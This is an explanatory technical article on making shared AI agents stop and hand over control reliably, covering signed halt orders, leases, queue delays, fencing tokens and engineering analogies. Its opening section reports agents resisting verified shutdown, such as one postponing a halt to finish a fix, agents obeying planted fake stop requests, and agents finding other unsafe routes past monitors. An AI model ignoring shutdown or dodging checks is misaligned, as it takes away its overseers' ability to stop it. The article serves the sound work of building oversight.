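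With that check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of the software repairs, 3.6% of the command-line tasks and 1.4% of the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two sets without any check, and planted false stop requests in files and query results that the agent read. The figures below are for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
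|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a signature check, a model has to guess whether a request is genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed, so it also obeyed most impostors. Fable 5 and Qwen were almost never fooled, but they ignored many genuine requests. A signature check largely removes this trade-off. A shared agent needs one even more, because it has several genuine operators and must apply a halt rule.

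Agents didn't always stop after a shutdown request was verified. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the software had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another case, it was told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop immediately, but it decided to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. In 77% of the failures in runs without a check, the agent kept going without formally refusing or postponing the shutdown.

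The best current models are much better at stopping when asked than GPT-4o was. Fable 5 had no failures in 3,000 command-line tests with the check available. But those tests used 50 tasks and six wordings, and it failed nearly a quarter of the time when the surrounding software presented the request differently. Asking an agent to stop is a reasonable way to get a tidy stop and an explanation, as long as something else stops it if that fails.

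### Stopping the agent from outside

Enforcement means that software outside the model stops carrying out the model's requests. Munirathinam built a simple program that read every result on its way back to the agent and ended the run as soon as it found a halt notice. Across six models, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt notice, with no further actions, and none of the 60 runs without one. When the same models received the halt notice without this program, 28 of 120 runs stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models, including the fairly recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only 8 of 100 runs.

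The 120 out of 120 result shows that the software worked on a mock task. As Munirathinam acknowledges, it isn't a finding about AI behaviour, because the program couldn't do otherwise once it detected the notice. The design is also not quite suited to emergencies, because the program checks for halts only in the results of the agent's actions. It can't detect a halt until an action returns, and anyone who controls a server that the agent reads from can stop the agent. A separate halt channel that accepts only signed orders avoids both problems.

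Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend building shutdown outside the agent's reasoning loop, as a privilege of the system the agent runs on. Their report on managing AI agents accompanies the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They cite similar advice from Singapore's technology regulator, which examined OpenClaw and recommended putting kill switches where the agent can't tamper with them.

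Moving the stop control out of the model is not enough if the conventional software is badly written. Most developers build agents on frameworks, which are ready-made packages with controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework. Khan's standard for cancellation was that nothing further from a run may take effect after the software reports a stop. Khan set similar standards for pauses, rejections and restarts, and none of the six frameworks met every standard.

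Some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, typically because the tool ran in a separate thread that received no stop signal. Others finished after their time limit should have ended them. In the five frameworks that can pause an action for human approval, the pause held back that action but not others launched in the same step. For example, Team A might reject the deletion of a table while a parallel action emails its customers. These tests used small programs with no language model, so a better-behaved model wouldn't fix the problem.

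Khan's remedy is to route every action with an outside effect through a gate, which lets nothing more through from a run once that run is cancelled. The gate blocked every violation that Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no way around the gate. If the maintenance agent also holds its own database password, for example, it can bypass the gate. The gate also can't recall an action that it let through just before the halt, so the 20 seconds still count toward the stop time.

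### When the order can't get through

In the cases so far, the halt order has always arrived. But a network fault may cut team A off from the agent just as the agent goes wrong. Resending the order makes delivery more likely, but no message protocol can guarantee delivery over a link that may lose every message.

The two generals problem, a result in distributed computing, shows that confirmations don't solve this either. Two generals win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes attacking at dawn but needs to know that the message arrived. The other confirms, but then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

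No cleverer exchange would help. Suppose some protocol guaranteed that the generals always act alike, and consider the case in which they attack after the fewest delivered messages. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general would attack even if the enemy had captured it. The other general must then attack as well, or the guarantee fails. But now they have attacked after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the fewest. They can avoid this contradiction only by attacking after no messages at all, in which case the messages had no influence on the decision.

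Team A faces this problem if it wants to start repairing its tables exactly when the agent stops changing them. If no confirmation arrives, team A can't tell whether the link lost the order or the confirmation.

A permit that lapses unless someone renews it avoids the problem. The agent may act only while it holds the permit, so team A can halt it when the link is down by doing nothing. The impossibility proof covers only messages, but a permit also relies on a clock, so after enough time has passed, team A knows that the agent has stopped even if it hears nothing from the agent.

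Computer scientists call such a permit a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 so that a file server could lend out data without waiting forever for a crashed computer to return it. Leases also work for AI agents if the program that executes the actions, not the model, holds the lease and enforces its expiry, and if that program's clock is reasonably accurate.

Suppose the permit lasts 30 seconds and the clock may be off by 1%. The permit then lasts at most 30.3 seconds of real time. The agent might begin its longest action just before the permit expires, and it still needs to reach the safe state, so the bound is

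30.3 + 20 + 5 = 55.3 seconds after the last renewal.

This calculation requires no assumption about network delays, provided the program counts the 30 seconds from when it requested the renewal, not from when the answer arrived. A renewal that takes a minute to arrive has then already expired. The program can also refuse to begin a 20-second action unless the permit has at least 20 seconds left. This cuts the bound to 35.3 seconds and rarely blocks an action, because a program that renews every five seconds nearly always has that much time left.

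Ordinary computer clocks are far more accurate than 1%, but a program can still act on an expired permit because a cloud provider can freeze its virtual machine for a minute and then resume it. A program that checked its permit just before the freeze might send a deletion just after it. The database should therefore check the permit's expiry time itself and refuse any request that arrives late.

A longer permit lets the agent keep running through a longer network fault, but it also takes longer to expire. A 30-second permit renewed every five seconds tolerates an outage of roughly 25 seconds. A five-minute permit would outlast most brief faults, but if renewals stopped, the agent could take up to 303 + 25 = 328 seconds to halt. Permits are a backup for signed halt orders, which still stop the agent within 26 seconds when the link works.

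With several operators, someone has to decide whose renewals count. If all three teams must renew, any one of them can halt the agent by not renewing, but a single broken link also halts it. If one renewal is enough, the agent keeps running when two links break, but no team can halt it just by not renewing. In general, an agent that needs renewals from r of its n operators halts when n − r + 1 of them stop renewing. To match a k-of-n halt rule, the permit should therefore require n − k + 1 renewals.

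Suppose each team's link is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, in outages much longer than the permit.

| Renewals required | Silent teams needed to halt | Time lost to broken links |
|---|---|---|
| All three | One | about 26 hours a year |
| Any two | Two | about 1.6 minutes a year |
| Any one | Three | well under a second a year |

The real figures for the last two rows would be worse, because some faults affect every link at once. For example, if the agent's own connection fails, it loses every link and stops under all three rules.

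Giving each team a second, independent link avoids nearly all of the 26 hours of downtime while still requiring all three renewals. If each link is down 0.1% of the time, a team loses both only one millionth of the time, and requiring all three renewals stops the agent for about 1.6 minutes a year. Combining an any-one halt rule with permits that need only one renewal would also avoid the 26 hours, but it is a worse fix because team A could then halt the agent only while its link works, and anyone who cut the link would take that power away.

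A missing renewal is also harder to investigate than a signed order. If team C halts the agent by withholding its renewal, the team can blame the network, and the log may not show otherwise. An operator who wants to halt the agent should also send a signed order, even though the order may not arrive.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets a renewable time limit on autonomous work, which is a slow version of a permit. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a more detailed protocol. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, and is not an adopted standard. Under its protocol, when a decision needs a human, the software running the agent blocks all changes and contacts designated people in a listed order. If the list runs out, the software suspends or ends the session.

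Under Sato's protocol, silence counts only after the agent has asked a question, so losing contact during routine work wouldn't halt it. The draft also lets whoever configures the system choose what happens after a timeout, including letting the agent resume. Silence would then count as consent, when in an emergency it should halt the agent.

### Sub-agents and jobs handed to other systems

An agent may start sub-agents and instruct them to do parts of its work. By default, OpenClaw lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents down to five levels, with up to five active at a time under each agent. In principle, that allows 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants. The system is in its safe state only when all its parts are, so its stop time is the longest combined delivery, action and settling time of any part.

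Products differ in how far a stop reaches. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat cancels the agent's work and all its active sub-agents, then reports how many it stopped and how many it couldn't. A similar command for programmers doesn't reach the sub-agents unless it names a specific run. Stopping a parent agent also doesn't stop commands that its sub-agents deliberately started in the background. OpenClaw's help page advises users to ask the agent to kill these background processes, so the agent itself must carry out the halt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one keyboard shortcut cancels the current reply, and another, pressed twice within three seconds, kills all background sub-agents.

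Some sub-agents also restart or resume after being stopped or interrupted. On the platform described in Cloudflare's *Sub agents*, a forcibly stopped sub-agent restarts with its stored data intact the next time its parent calls it, so a halt should stop the parent first. In OpenClaw's current version, an explicit stop is final, but sub-agents interrupted by a restart resume automatically if their operator's authorisation is still valid, even if someone killed the host program. Someone who stopped the agent by switching off its host computer could therefore find the sub-agents working again after switching it back on.

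Cutting off access avoids having to find every sub-agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, describes deriving sub-agents' credentials from the main agent's, so that revoking the main agent's credential also invalidates theirs. But an outside service refuses a revoked credential only after news of the revocation reaches it, so this method, like any other halt, depends on a message being delivered.

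Permits can solve this too, if no sub-agent's permit outlasts its parent's. The 55.3-second bound then holds at any depth, as long as no sub-agent has a longer uninterruptible action or takes longer to settle. If each agent gave its sub-agents a fresh 30-second permit, every level could add another 30.3 seconds. With five levels of sub-agents, the deepest could take 6 × 30.3 + 25 = 206.8 seconds to stop.

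Jobs that the agent has handed to other systems are often the hardest to stop. A database may continue a long query after the agent disconnects, and a scheduler will start a deletion set for 2 am even if the agent has been shut down. Before submitting such a job, the program that executes the agent's actions should record the job and the command that cancels it. It should then run these cancel commands as part of any halt. Where possible, the receiving system should also require a valid permit before each step.

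Some jobs can't be cancelled. If the maintenance agent asks a storage provider to move team B's records and the transfer takes 40 minutes, the transfer counts as an uninterruptible action, and the stop time rises from 26 seconds to over 40 minutes. The builder can split the transfer into batches of at most 20 seconds, or prevent the agent from starting it without the operators' explicit agreement.

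## Keeping the halt out of the work queue

The maintenance agent's 26-second stop time is based on a halt order going straight to the program that carries out the agent's actions. To avoid building a separate path, a builder may want to send the halt through the agent's existing work queue as the most urgent request. The three teams already know how to use the queue, and most queues let people mark a request as urgent.

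Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how long such a halt would wait.

### How long a halt waits in line

Suppose jobs arrive independently at random, at an average of λ per minute, and the agent does one at a time. Let S be the length of a job and E[S] its average. The agent is then busy for a share ρ = λE[S] of the time. For the three teams, E[S] is 10 minutes and λ is 0.08 (4.8 jobs an hour), so ρ is 0.8. Halts are too rare to affect the queue.

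A halt that goes to the front of the queue, but doesn't interrupt the current job, waits only for that job to end. The agent is busy with probability ρ, and a job in progress at a random moment has an average of E[S²] / 2E[S] left to run. The average wait is therefore

W(front) = ρ × E[S²] / 2E[S] = λE[S²] / 2.

A halt that waits its turn also has to wait for the jobs ahead of it. If the average wait is W, an average of λW jobs are in line, and each takes E[S]. So W = W(front) + ρW, which gives

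W(turn) = W(front) / (1 − ρ).

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which requires knowing how much job lengths vary. A common assumption is that they are exponentially distributed, which means that many jobs are short, a few are very long, and the time a job has already taken does not help predict how much longer it will take. E[S²] is then 2 × 10² = 200, so a halt at the front of the queue waits an average of 0.08 × 200 / 2 = 8 minutes, and a halt that waits its turn waits an average of 8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes. A halt that interrupts the job waits at most 20 seconds, the length of the longest uninterruptible action.

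| Job lengths (average 10 minutes) | Halt waits its turn | Halt goes to the front | Halt interrupts the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | 20 minutes on average | 4 minutes on average | 20 seconds at most |
| Exponential | 40 minutes on average | 8 minutes on average | 20 seconds at most |
| Nine in ten take 2 minutes, one in ten takes 82 | 135 minutes on average | 27 minutes on average | 20 seconds at most |

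The mean job length is the same in all three rows. In general, both average waits are proportional to 1 + C², where C² is the variance of the job length divided by the square of its mean. In the last row, the 82-minute jobs take up 82% of the agent's working time, so a halt that arrives while the agent is busy usually arrives during one of them.

These averages are too low because they assume that halts come at random moments. Operators usually order a halt because of something the agent is doing, so the agent is busy at the time. If job lengths are exponentially distributed, counting only the times when the agent is busy raises the average waits from 8 and 40 minutes to 10 and 50. Teams also tend to submit jobs in bursts, which lengthens the queue. And if a malfunctioning agent adds jobs to its own queue faster than it finishes them, the queue grows without limit.

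A more basic problem is that a halt at the front of the queue doesn't take effect until the current job ends, so it can only prevent the next job. If the current job is deleting team A's rows, it will finish deleting them before the agent halts.

Even a short average wait would not rule out long ones. With exponential job lengths, 4% of halts at the front of the queue and 44% of those that wait their turn wait more than half an hour, and there is no upper limit. Interrupting the job sets a maximum wait that depends on the longest single action, which the builder can measure and limit. The waits in the other two columns depend on the mix of jobs, which three teams change every day.

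### Stop messages in agent software

According to *Steering queue*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, a message that arrives while the agent is working can have one of several effects, depending on the settings. In "followup" mode, the message waits until the current run ends. In "interrupt" mode, the message aborts the run, but the agent then starts work on the new message, so this isn't a halt either.

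The default is "steer", which passes the message to the model between actions without interrupting one that is already running. If the model has requested several actions in sequence, a waiting message cancels those that haven't started, but only once the first has begun. It doesn't cancel any actions requested in parallel. The model then receives the message, and its response determines what happens next.

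According to the documentation, a plain-language request to stop doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. Authorised stop commands use a separate cancellation path and report what actually happened. This is the right design, though a frightened user may forget the difference between a message and a command.

The difference matters more when teams share an agent. By default, if an engineer on team B messages the agent while it is working for team A, the message joins A's run, which keeps A's permissions. An administrator can turn this off to keep the teams' work separate. B's message then waits for its own turn, and B normally isn't notified. Even a message like "please stop, you're in our tables" would wait until the run it was meant to stop had ended.

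A stop request that waits in the work queue may be dropped before the agent reads it. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a page from July 2026, gives a default limit of 20 waiting messages per conversation. When the queue is full, the software drops the oldest messages and keeps short summaries of them, so in a busy hour a stop request could be reduced to one line in a summary.

The same page describes a sensible order for carrying out a real stop command: the software cancels the waiting jobs before it aborts the active run, because otherwise the queue could start another job as soon as that run ended. It cancels only what the person is authorised to cancel, so whether B can stop A's run depends on permission settings, which act as a halt rule even if nobody thought of them as one. The teams should test whether B can stop A's run before they need to do it.

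### The separation property

The halt should work equally well however the agent schedules its routine actions. One can state this as a separation property:

When a halt becomes valid, the agent reaches its safe state within a fixed time T and stays there until an authorised restart. T is the same for every routine scheduling policy.

A single T has to work for every policy, including badly written ones and ones that let the agent choose its own jobs. The teams can then change their priorities and quotas without rechecking the halt. If each policy had its own T, a new quota for team C could lengthen team A's stop time without anyone noticing.

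Four conditions are enough to guarantee the property:

1. **Separate channel.** A valid halt order reaches the program that executes actions, and sets a halt flag there, within d seconds, however long the work queue is.
2. **No shared lock or resource.** Setting the flag and reaching the safe state never have to wait for anything that routine work can hold or use up.
3. **A check before every action.** The program reads the flag before each action and starts nothing if the flag is set. The agent has no other way to act, and only an authorised restart clears the flag.
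4. **Bounded actions.** Every action ends within a seconds of its flag check, either because it finishes or because the program aborts it. Reaching the safe state then takes at most s seconds.

To prove this, suppose a halt becomes valid at time t. Under the first two conditions, the program sets the flag by t + d. Under the third, any action still running after that passed its check earlier, so under the fourth, it ends by t + d + a. The agent then reaches its safe state by t + d + a + s, and the second condition ensures that nothing delays it on the way. The policy π determined which jobs were waiting and which action was running, but the limits d, a and s apply to all jobs and actions, so T = d + a + s works for every π. For the maintenance agent, T is 26 seconds, as before.

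This argument is about conventional programs, but it also applies to AI agents because it assumes nothing about the language model. Whatever action the model outputs next counts as part of π. The third condition matters most, because the proof no longer applies if the agent can reach the database by another route or edit the program that checks the flag.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that runtime monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as it works, is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study they describe, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A halt is much easier to enforce than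 most safety rules because it blocks every action, so the agent has no other route to find and the monitor doesn't have to judge which actions are unsafe.

The check also takes little time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checking an agent at seven points between forming a plan and recording the result, and blocking any action that lacks approval. In a partial implementation, each decision took less than ten microseconds. Reading a halt flag is simpler than the decisions in that test, which compared actions with a chain of delegated permissions.

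The second condition is probably the easiest to break by accident. The halt button may use the same login service as ordinary requests, and that service may reject team A for exceeding its quota. The program may be set to write a log entry before it halts, which it can't do if the runaway job has filled the disk. Or it may need a database connection to undo a half-written batch when the agent's jobs are using every connection. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, reserves three connections for administrators by default, and a halt needs a similar reserve.

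### Priority inversion

A shared lock can delay a halt even if the halt has the highest priority in the system. The best-known example of this kind of delay is from NASA's Mars Pathfinder, whose computer began resetting itself soon after the spacecraft landed in July 1997. Reeves, who led the flight software team, explains the cause in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997).

Eight times a second, a high-priority task had to distribute new data from the spacecraft's instruments. To pass data to the low-priority task that handled weather measurements, it needed a lock, which only one task could hold at a time. Medium-priority tasks sometimes interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The high-priority task then had to wait for the weather task, which had to wait for the medium-priority tasks, even though those didn't need the lock. If the high-priority task hadn't finished when the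 next cycle began, the software treated this as a fault and reset the computer. The spacecraft kept the data it had collected, but the rest of that day's planned activities had to wait until the next day.

Engineers call this priority inversion. The usual remedy is priority inheritance, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of a high-priority task waiting for that lock, so medium-priority tasks can't interrupt it. Pathfinder's operating system had this option, but it was switched off for the lock involved. The team reproduced the fault in the lab in under 18 hours, tested switching the option on, and sent the change to Mars.

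The team had seen the fault before landing but couldn't reproduce it. It occurred only under heavy load, and the tests before launch had used lower data rates than the lander achieved on Mars. Builders should therefore test the halt under heavy load, because an agent that needs halting may well be overloading its own system.

The maintenance agent could have the same problem. Suppose the program records each halt in a status table before it sets the flag, and a low-priority backup for team C has locked that table. Team B's data migration has a higher priority than the backup. The halt waits for the backup, which waits for B's migration, which is the job A is trying to stop.

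Priority inheritance would let the backup run ahead of the migration, but the halt would still have to wait for the backup to release the lock. If the backup is waiting for a slow storage provider or a reply from the language model, a higher priority won't speed it up. Inheritance works well for locks that tasks have to share, but a halt doesn't need a shared lock, because the program can set a flag in its own memory first and update the status table afterwards.

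### When other considerations outweigh a halt

Other considerations can outweigh a halt even when it reaches the program in time. Before each action, the software around an agent may check that the agent has permission, the budget allows the action and the data behind it are sound. Besanson (2026) calls these checks gates in *One Gate Is Not Enough* and examines what happens when software combines them.

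Suppose gate i gives an action a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 is a veto, and the software allows the action if the weighted total is high enough:

Σ wᵢsᵢ ≥ τ.

When one gate vetoes an action by scoring it zero, the others can still contribute up to the sum of their weights. Let L* be the largest sum of weights that remains when one gate is left out. Besanson shows that a vetoed action can get through exactly when the threshold τ is at most L*, because the remaining gates can then reach τ with full scores. If τ is higher than L*, a single veto always blocks the action.

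A halt reliably blocks an action only if the weights of all the other gates add up to less than τ. Suppose the halt has a weight of 0.5, permission and budget have 0.2 each, data quality has 0.1, and τ is 0.5. The halt has half of the total weight, but the other three gates also add up to 0.5, so an action can go ahead during a halt. Raising τ to 0.6 fixes this. If someone then adds a gate for energy use with a weight of 0.1, the other gates add up to 0.6 and the halt is no longer reliable, even though nobody changed the halt itself.

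Some weighted totals block every vetoed action, such as one with three gates of weight 1 and a threshold of 2.5. But Besanson also checked 264 combinations of weights and thresholds for three gates, and in the worst one, 48 of the 98 sets of responses that should have stopped an action let it through. Using the lowest score instead of the total blocks every vetoed action, whatever the weights. Access-control software has long had a similar standard rule, "deny-overrides", under which one refusal is enough to deny access. The teams can still use a weighted total to rank routine actions, as long as the halt isn't part of it.

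The timing of the checks matters too, because some gates change the action. In one of Besanson's simulations, an agent ordered stock. One gate replaced doubtful prices with trusted ones, and another compared the order with a spending cap. When the software ran every gate once, on the original order, 239 of 10,164 decisions led to orders over the cap at the corrected price. Running all the gates again on the corrected order eliminated these violations.

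The argument that this second round is sufficient holds only if nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. A halt can arrive in that gap, for example while the software waits ten minutes for a human to approve the action after checking the flag. The software should therefore check the flag last, after any approval, and any remaining delay before the action starts should count towards the limit a.

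### A robot, machinery law and Simplex

Engineers outside AI have long separated control from stopping. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, is a well-documented example. As *Lease Service* explains, a program needs a lease, a permit to control the robot, before it can give commands. Only one program at a time can own the lease for any part of the robot, and the robot rejects commands from programs with an older lease.

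Boston Dynamics uses a separate service to stop its robot. According to *E-Stop Service*, someone first lists the devices that can stop the robot and how often each must check in. At each check-in, the device must answer a new challenge from the robot to show that the link is live. The robot allows power to its motors only if every listed device has registered, has checked in within its time limit and isn't signalling a stop. These conditions don't mention the lease, so an operator who has no control over the robot can still stop it. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* adds that the robot can have several emergency stops, in hardware and software, and any one of them keeps the motors off. In effect, any one operator can halt the robot, and it can run only while every operator keeps renewing its permit.

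The builder still has to set up the stop service well. Cutting the power abruptly makes the robot drop, so the documentation recommends an alternative stop that makes it sit down first. The time limit for check-ins from the main stop device can be as long as 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours), and at that setting a missed check-in would stop the robot too late to be useful in an emergency. Since version 3.3 of the software, the robot can also run without the stop service.

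The law requires a similar separation in factories. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), if a machine has more than one control position, using one must prevent the use of the others, "except for stop controls and emergency stops", so an operator who is locked out of driving the machine can still stop it. The emergency stop must also work in every operating mode, and a lost connection must not prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the 2006 directive it replaces has the rule on control positions in almost the same words.

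This is only a model for the three teams to copy, because a database agent, unlike an AI-controlled factory robot, isn't machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation.

Spot and factory machines can usually stop by cutting the power, but an aircraft in flight can't. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s, is for systems that need active control to stay safe. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, while a much simpler one that engineers can check thoroughly stands by. A small decision program monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can do irreparable damage. In a 2001 article,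 Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

Simplex depends on knowing the set R of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety. The decision program has to switch to the simple controller early enough that the system can't leave R before the switch is complete. The system then stays safe however unreliable the complex controller is. Sha's group let people load faulty control programs onto a machine that balances a pendulum upright, and the simple controller took over before the pendulum fell.

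For an AI agent, the simple controller would be a short conventional program that brings the agent's work to a safe state, for example by finishing or reversing a switch between database servers. Here too, the program must be able to repair every state that the agent can reach during the stop time. Engineers can calculate R for a pendulum from the laws of physics, but nobody can calculate it for an agent with free access to the internet. The calculation is feasible for the maintenance agent if the database keeps a log that can be used to reverse every change and the agent can't delete that log.

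### The risks of a separate channel

A separate halt channel is one more thing that can break or be attacked. It needs its own keys, network connection and software. If one of the keys expires, the halt fails, possibly the first time anyone needs it. Anyone who gains control of the channel can stop the work of all three teams.

These are real drawbacks, but an attacker gains much less from the halt channel than from the work queue. If the channel accepts only orders to stop, the worst an intruder can do with it is keep the agent in its safe state. An intruder with access to the work queue could order the agent to delete records. The channel can also be very simple because it carries only one kind of order, so it is easier to check than a queue with priorities and quotas. This argument is weaker when stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation.

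A broken channel is mainly a problem when nobody knows it's broken. Suppose it fails once every ten years on average, and operators discover the failure only at the next test. The channel would be out of order about 5% of the time with annual tests, and about 0.1% with weekly tests. Permits that need frequent renewal give more protection, because the agent then halts if it loses contact.

The halt channel may also depend on some of the same systems as the work queue, even if it looks separate. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. The company said the separate network its engineers kept for such outages was also down, so they had to travel to the data centres. For the three teams, a halt button that relies on the same cloud provider, login service and domain name as the work queue adds little protection. They should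 list what each path depends on and remove any dependencies the two share.

The settings that control the channel need protection too. Boston Dynamics' programming library for its Spot robot includes a function that replaces the list of stop devices with a single one. If A, B and C shared the robot, C could use this function to make itself the only team able to stop the robot through this service. Changing the list cuts power to the motors, so A and B would see the robot drop, but they might mistake this for an ordinary fault and let C restart it. Each team should be able to halt a shared agent on its own and should lose that power only if it consents.

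## Taking control from the agent or from another operator

If teams A and B both halt the maintenance agent in the same second, it stops regardless of whose order arrived first. But if both try to take control of it, only one can succeed, so there must be a way to decide which.

A takeover is harder to guarantee than a halt because only one operator can control the agent at a time. Suppose the builder promises that any operator who asks for control will get it within T seconds and keep it for at least D seconds, where D is greater than T. Operators A and B both ask at time t. A gets control between t and t + T and keeps it for longer than T seconds, so A is in control at t + T. By the same reasoning, B is also in control at t + T, which is impossible. The builder can therefore make this promise to only one operator. Operators could take turns instead, but then an operator might have to wait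 in a queue for control.

A network fault makes the conflict worse. Suppose the agent runs on two machines that have lost contact with each other, and team A can reach only one while team B can reach only the other. Both machines stop if both teams order a halt, but if both teams take over, each machine follows a different team's commands, and the two may write conflicting changes to the same database. Ruling this out requires refusing at least one of the takeovers.

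The builder can still promise every operator the first step of a takeover, which is removing whoever is in control. The program that executes the agent's actions can do this in the same way as a halt, within the same 26 seconds. Only the choice of the next controller needs a further rule. But if a takeover request stops the agent, whoever sends it must satisfy the halt rule. Otherwise, under a two-of-three rule, a single team could halt the agent by asking to take it over.

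### The steps of a takeover

Suppose team A is directing a data migration by hand, and team B wants control. The takeover has five steps:

1. **Request.** B sends a signed request, and the program checks that B may take control.
2. **Revocation.** The program stops accepting A's commands and brings the work to a safe state, as in a halt.
3. **Transfer.** The program records B as the new holder of control.
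4. **Confirmation.** The program tells B that it has control and where the work stopped, and tells A and C who the new holder is. B sends no commands until this message arrives.
5. **Rejection of late commands.** The program and the database refuse anything that A sent before losing control but that arrives afterwards.

The last step is the easiest to forget. Just before losing control, A may have ordered the agent to delete the old copy of the customer table. If that step is skipped and a slow network delivers the order a minute later, the agent could delete the copy that B has just decided to keep.

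The usual remedy in distributed computing is a "fencing token", a term that Martin Kleppmann popularised in a 2016 article on locks. The token is a number that increases every time control changes hands, and every command carries its sender's number. If A holds token 7 and B takes over with token 8, the database rejects A's delayed deletion when it arrives because 7 is less than 8. Spot's lease works similarly.

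In many versions, the database stores the highest number it has received. If A's deletion arrives before B's first command, that number is still 7 and the deletion goes through. The program should therefore send the database the new number before it confirms the takeover to B. If the agent works on four databases, B doesn't fully have control until all four have the new number.

The database should check the token when an action starts as well as when the job joins the work queue. Otherwise, the jobs that A left in the queue would run while B is in control. B can resubmit any it wants done under token 8.

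The program also has to store the counter permanently. If the counter goes back to 1 when the program restarts, an old command numbered 7 outranks a new one numbered 1. If B's confirmation gets lost and B asks again, the program should repeat the 8, because issuing a 9 would make the database refuse commands that B had already sent.

Tokens work equally well when a human takes over from the AI agent. Actions by the agent and its sub-agents carry the number that was current when the agent was in control, so they fail after a takeover, even if the language model doesn't detect it. This depends on the conventional software attaching and checking the numbers. The software still needs to check signatures, because the number doesn't prove who sent a command.

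### Rules for rival takeovers

When two operators want control, the builder can choose between four simple rules.

| Rule | Who gets control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rank | The highest-ranked operator who asks | That operator may be offline, or may be the one making the mistake |
| Latest request wins | Whoever asked last | Two determined operators can keep taking control back |
| Consent of the holder | Whoever the current holder agrees to | The holder may refuse or fail to answer |
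| Halt when contested | Nobody, until the operators settle it | Some systems can't safely stop |

Airbus airliners use a "latest request wins" rule. Each pilot has a sidestick that moves independently of the other. According to Airbus's operating manual for A320 crews, if both pilots move their sticks at once, the flight computers add the two signals, up to the equivalent of one stick at full deflection. A pilot who wants sole control holds down a red button on the stick, which disables the other stick. The same button disconnects the autopilot, so a pilot can use it to take over from the machine or from a colleague. If both pilots press their buttons, the last one to press gets priority, even if the other is the captain.

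A pilot who holds the button for more than 40 seconds can then let go and keep priority, which is useful if the other pilot has collapsed onto the stick. Even then, either pilot can reactivate the disabled stick by briefly pressing either button. A light and a recorded voice signal each change of priority.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, showed the weakness of this rule. According to the French investigators' final report, the pilot in the left seat announced a takeover and took priority, but the other pilot took it back almost immediately without saying so. The button gave the left-seat pilot control for only a moment, though this doesn't explain the crash, because the aircraft had already stalled. On AirAsia Flight 8501 in 2014, the captain pushed forward while the first officer pulled back, and their inputs partly cancelled out.

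FlytBase, which sells software for running drones remotely, uses the same rule. According to its *Drone Access Control*, an operator clicks "Take Control" and confirms, and the other operators then see who is controlling the drone.

A drone may have several ground stations, typically laptops with a pilot at each. MAVLink, a widely used set of messages for communicating with drones, has messages for taking control in its *Dialect*, though they are still marked as work in progress. They let a ground station that takes control specify whether later requests succeed automatically, so that the latest request wins, or need its permission.

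If a request for control needs permission, the drone rejects it and notifies the station in control. The pilot there can release the drone or allow a takeover, in which case the other station has 10 seconds to ask again. The draft guide *Multi GCS protocol* notes that releasing the drone leaves it with no controller until the second request arrives, while allowing a takeover keeps the first station in control until then. An aircraft in flight needs the second option, but an interval with nobody in control is harmless for a database agent that is in its safe state.

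MAVLink treats a request for control as refused if the holder doesn't answer within a set time of 3 to 60 seconds, so a holder who has fainted keeps control. A reviewer of the draft guide suggested in 2024 that a short break in the holder's connection should make the drone available for takeover, and that a longer break should leave it with no controller. This would help if the holder's laptop crashed, but not if the holder collapsed while the laptop was still working.

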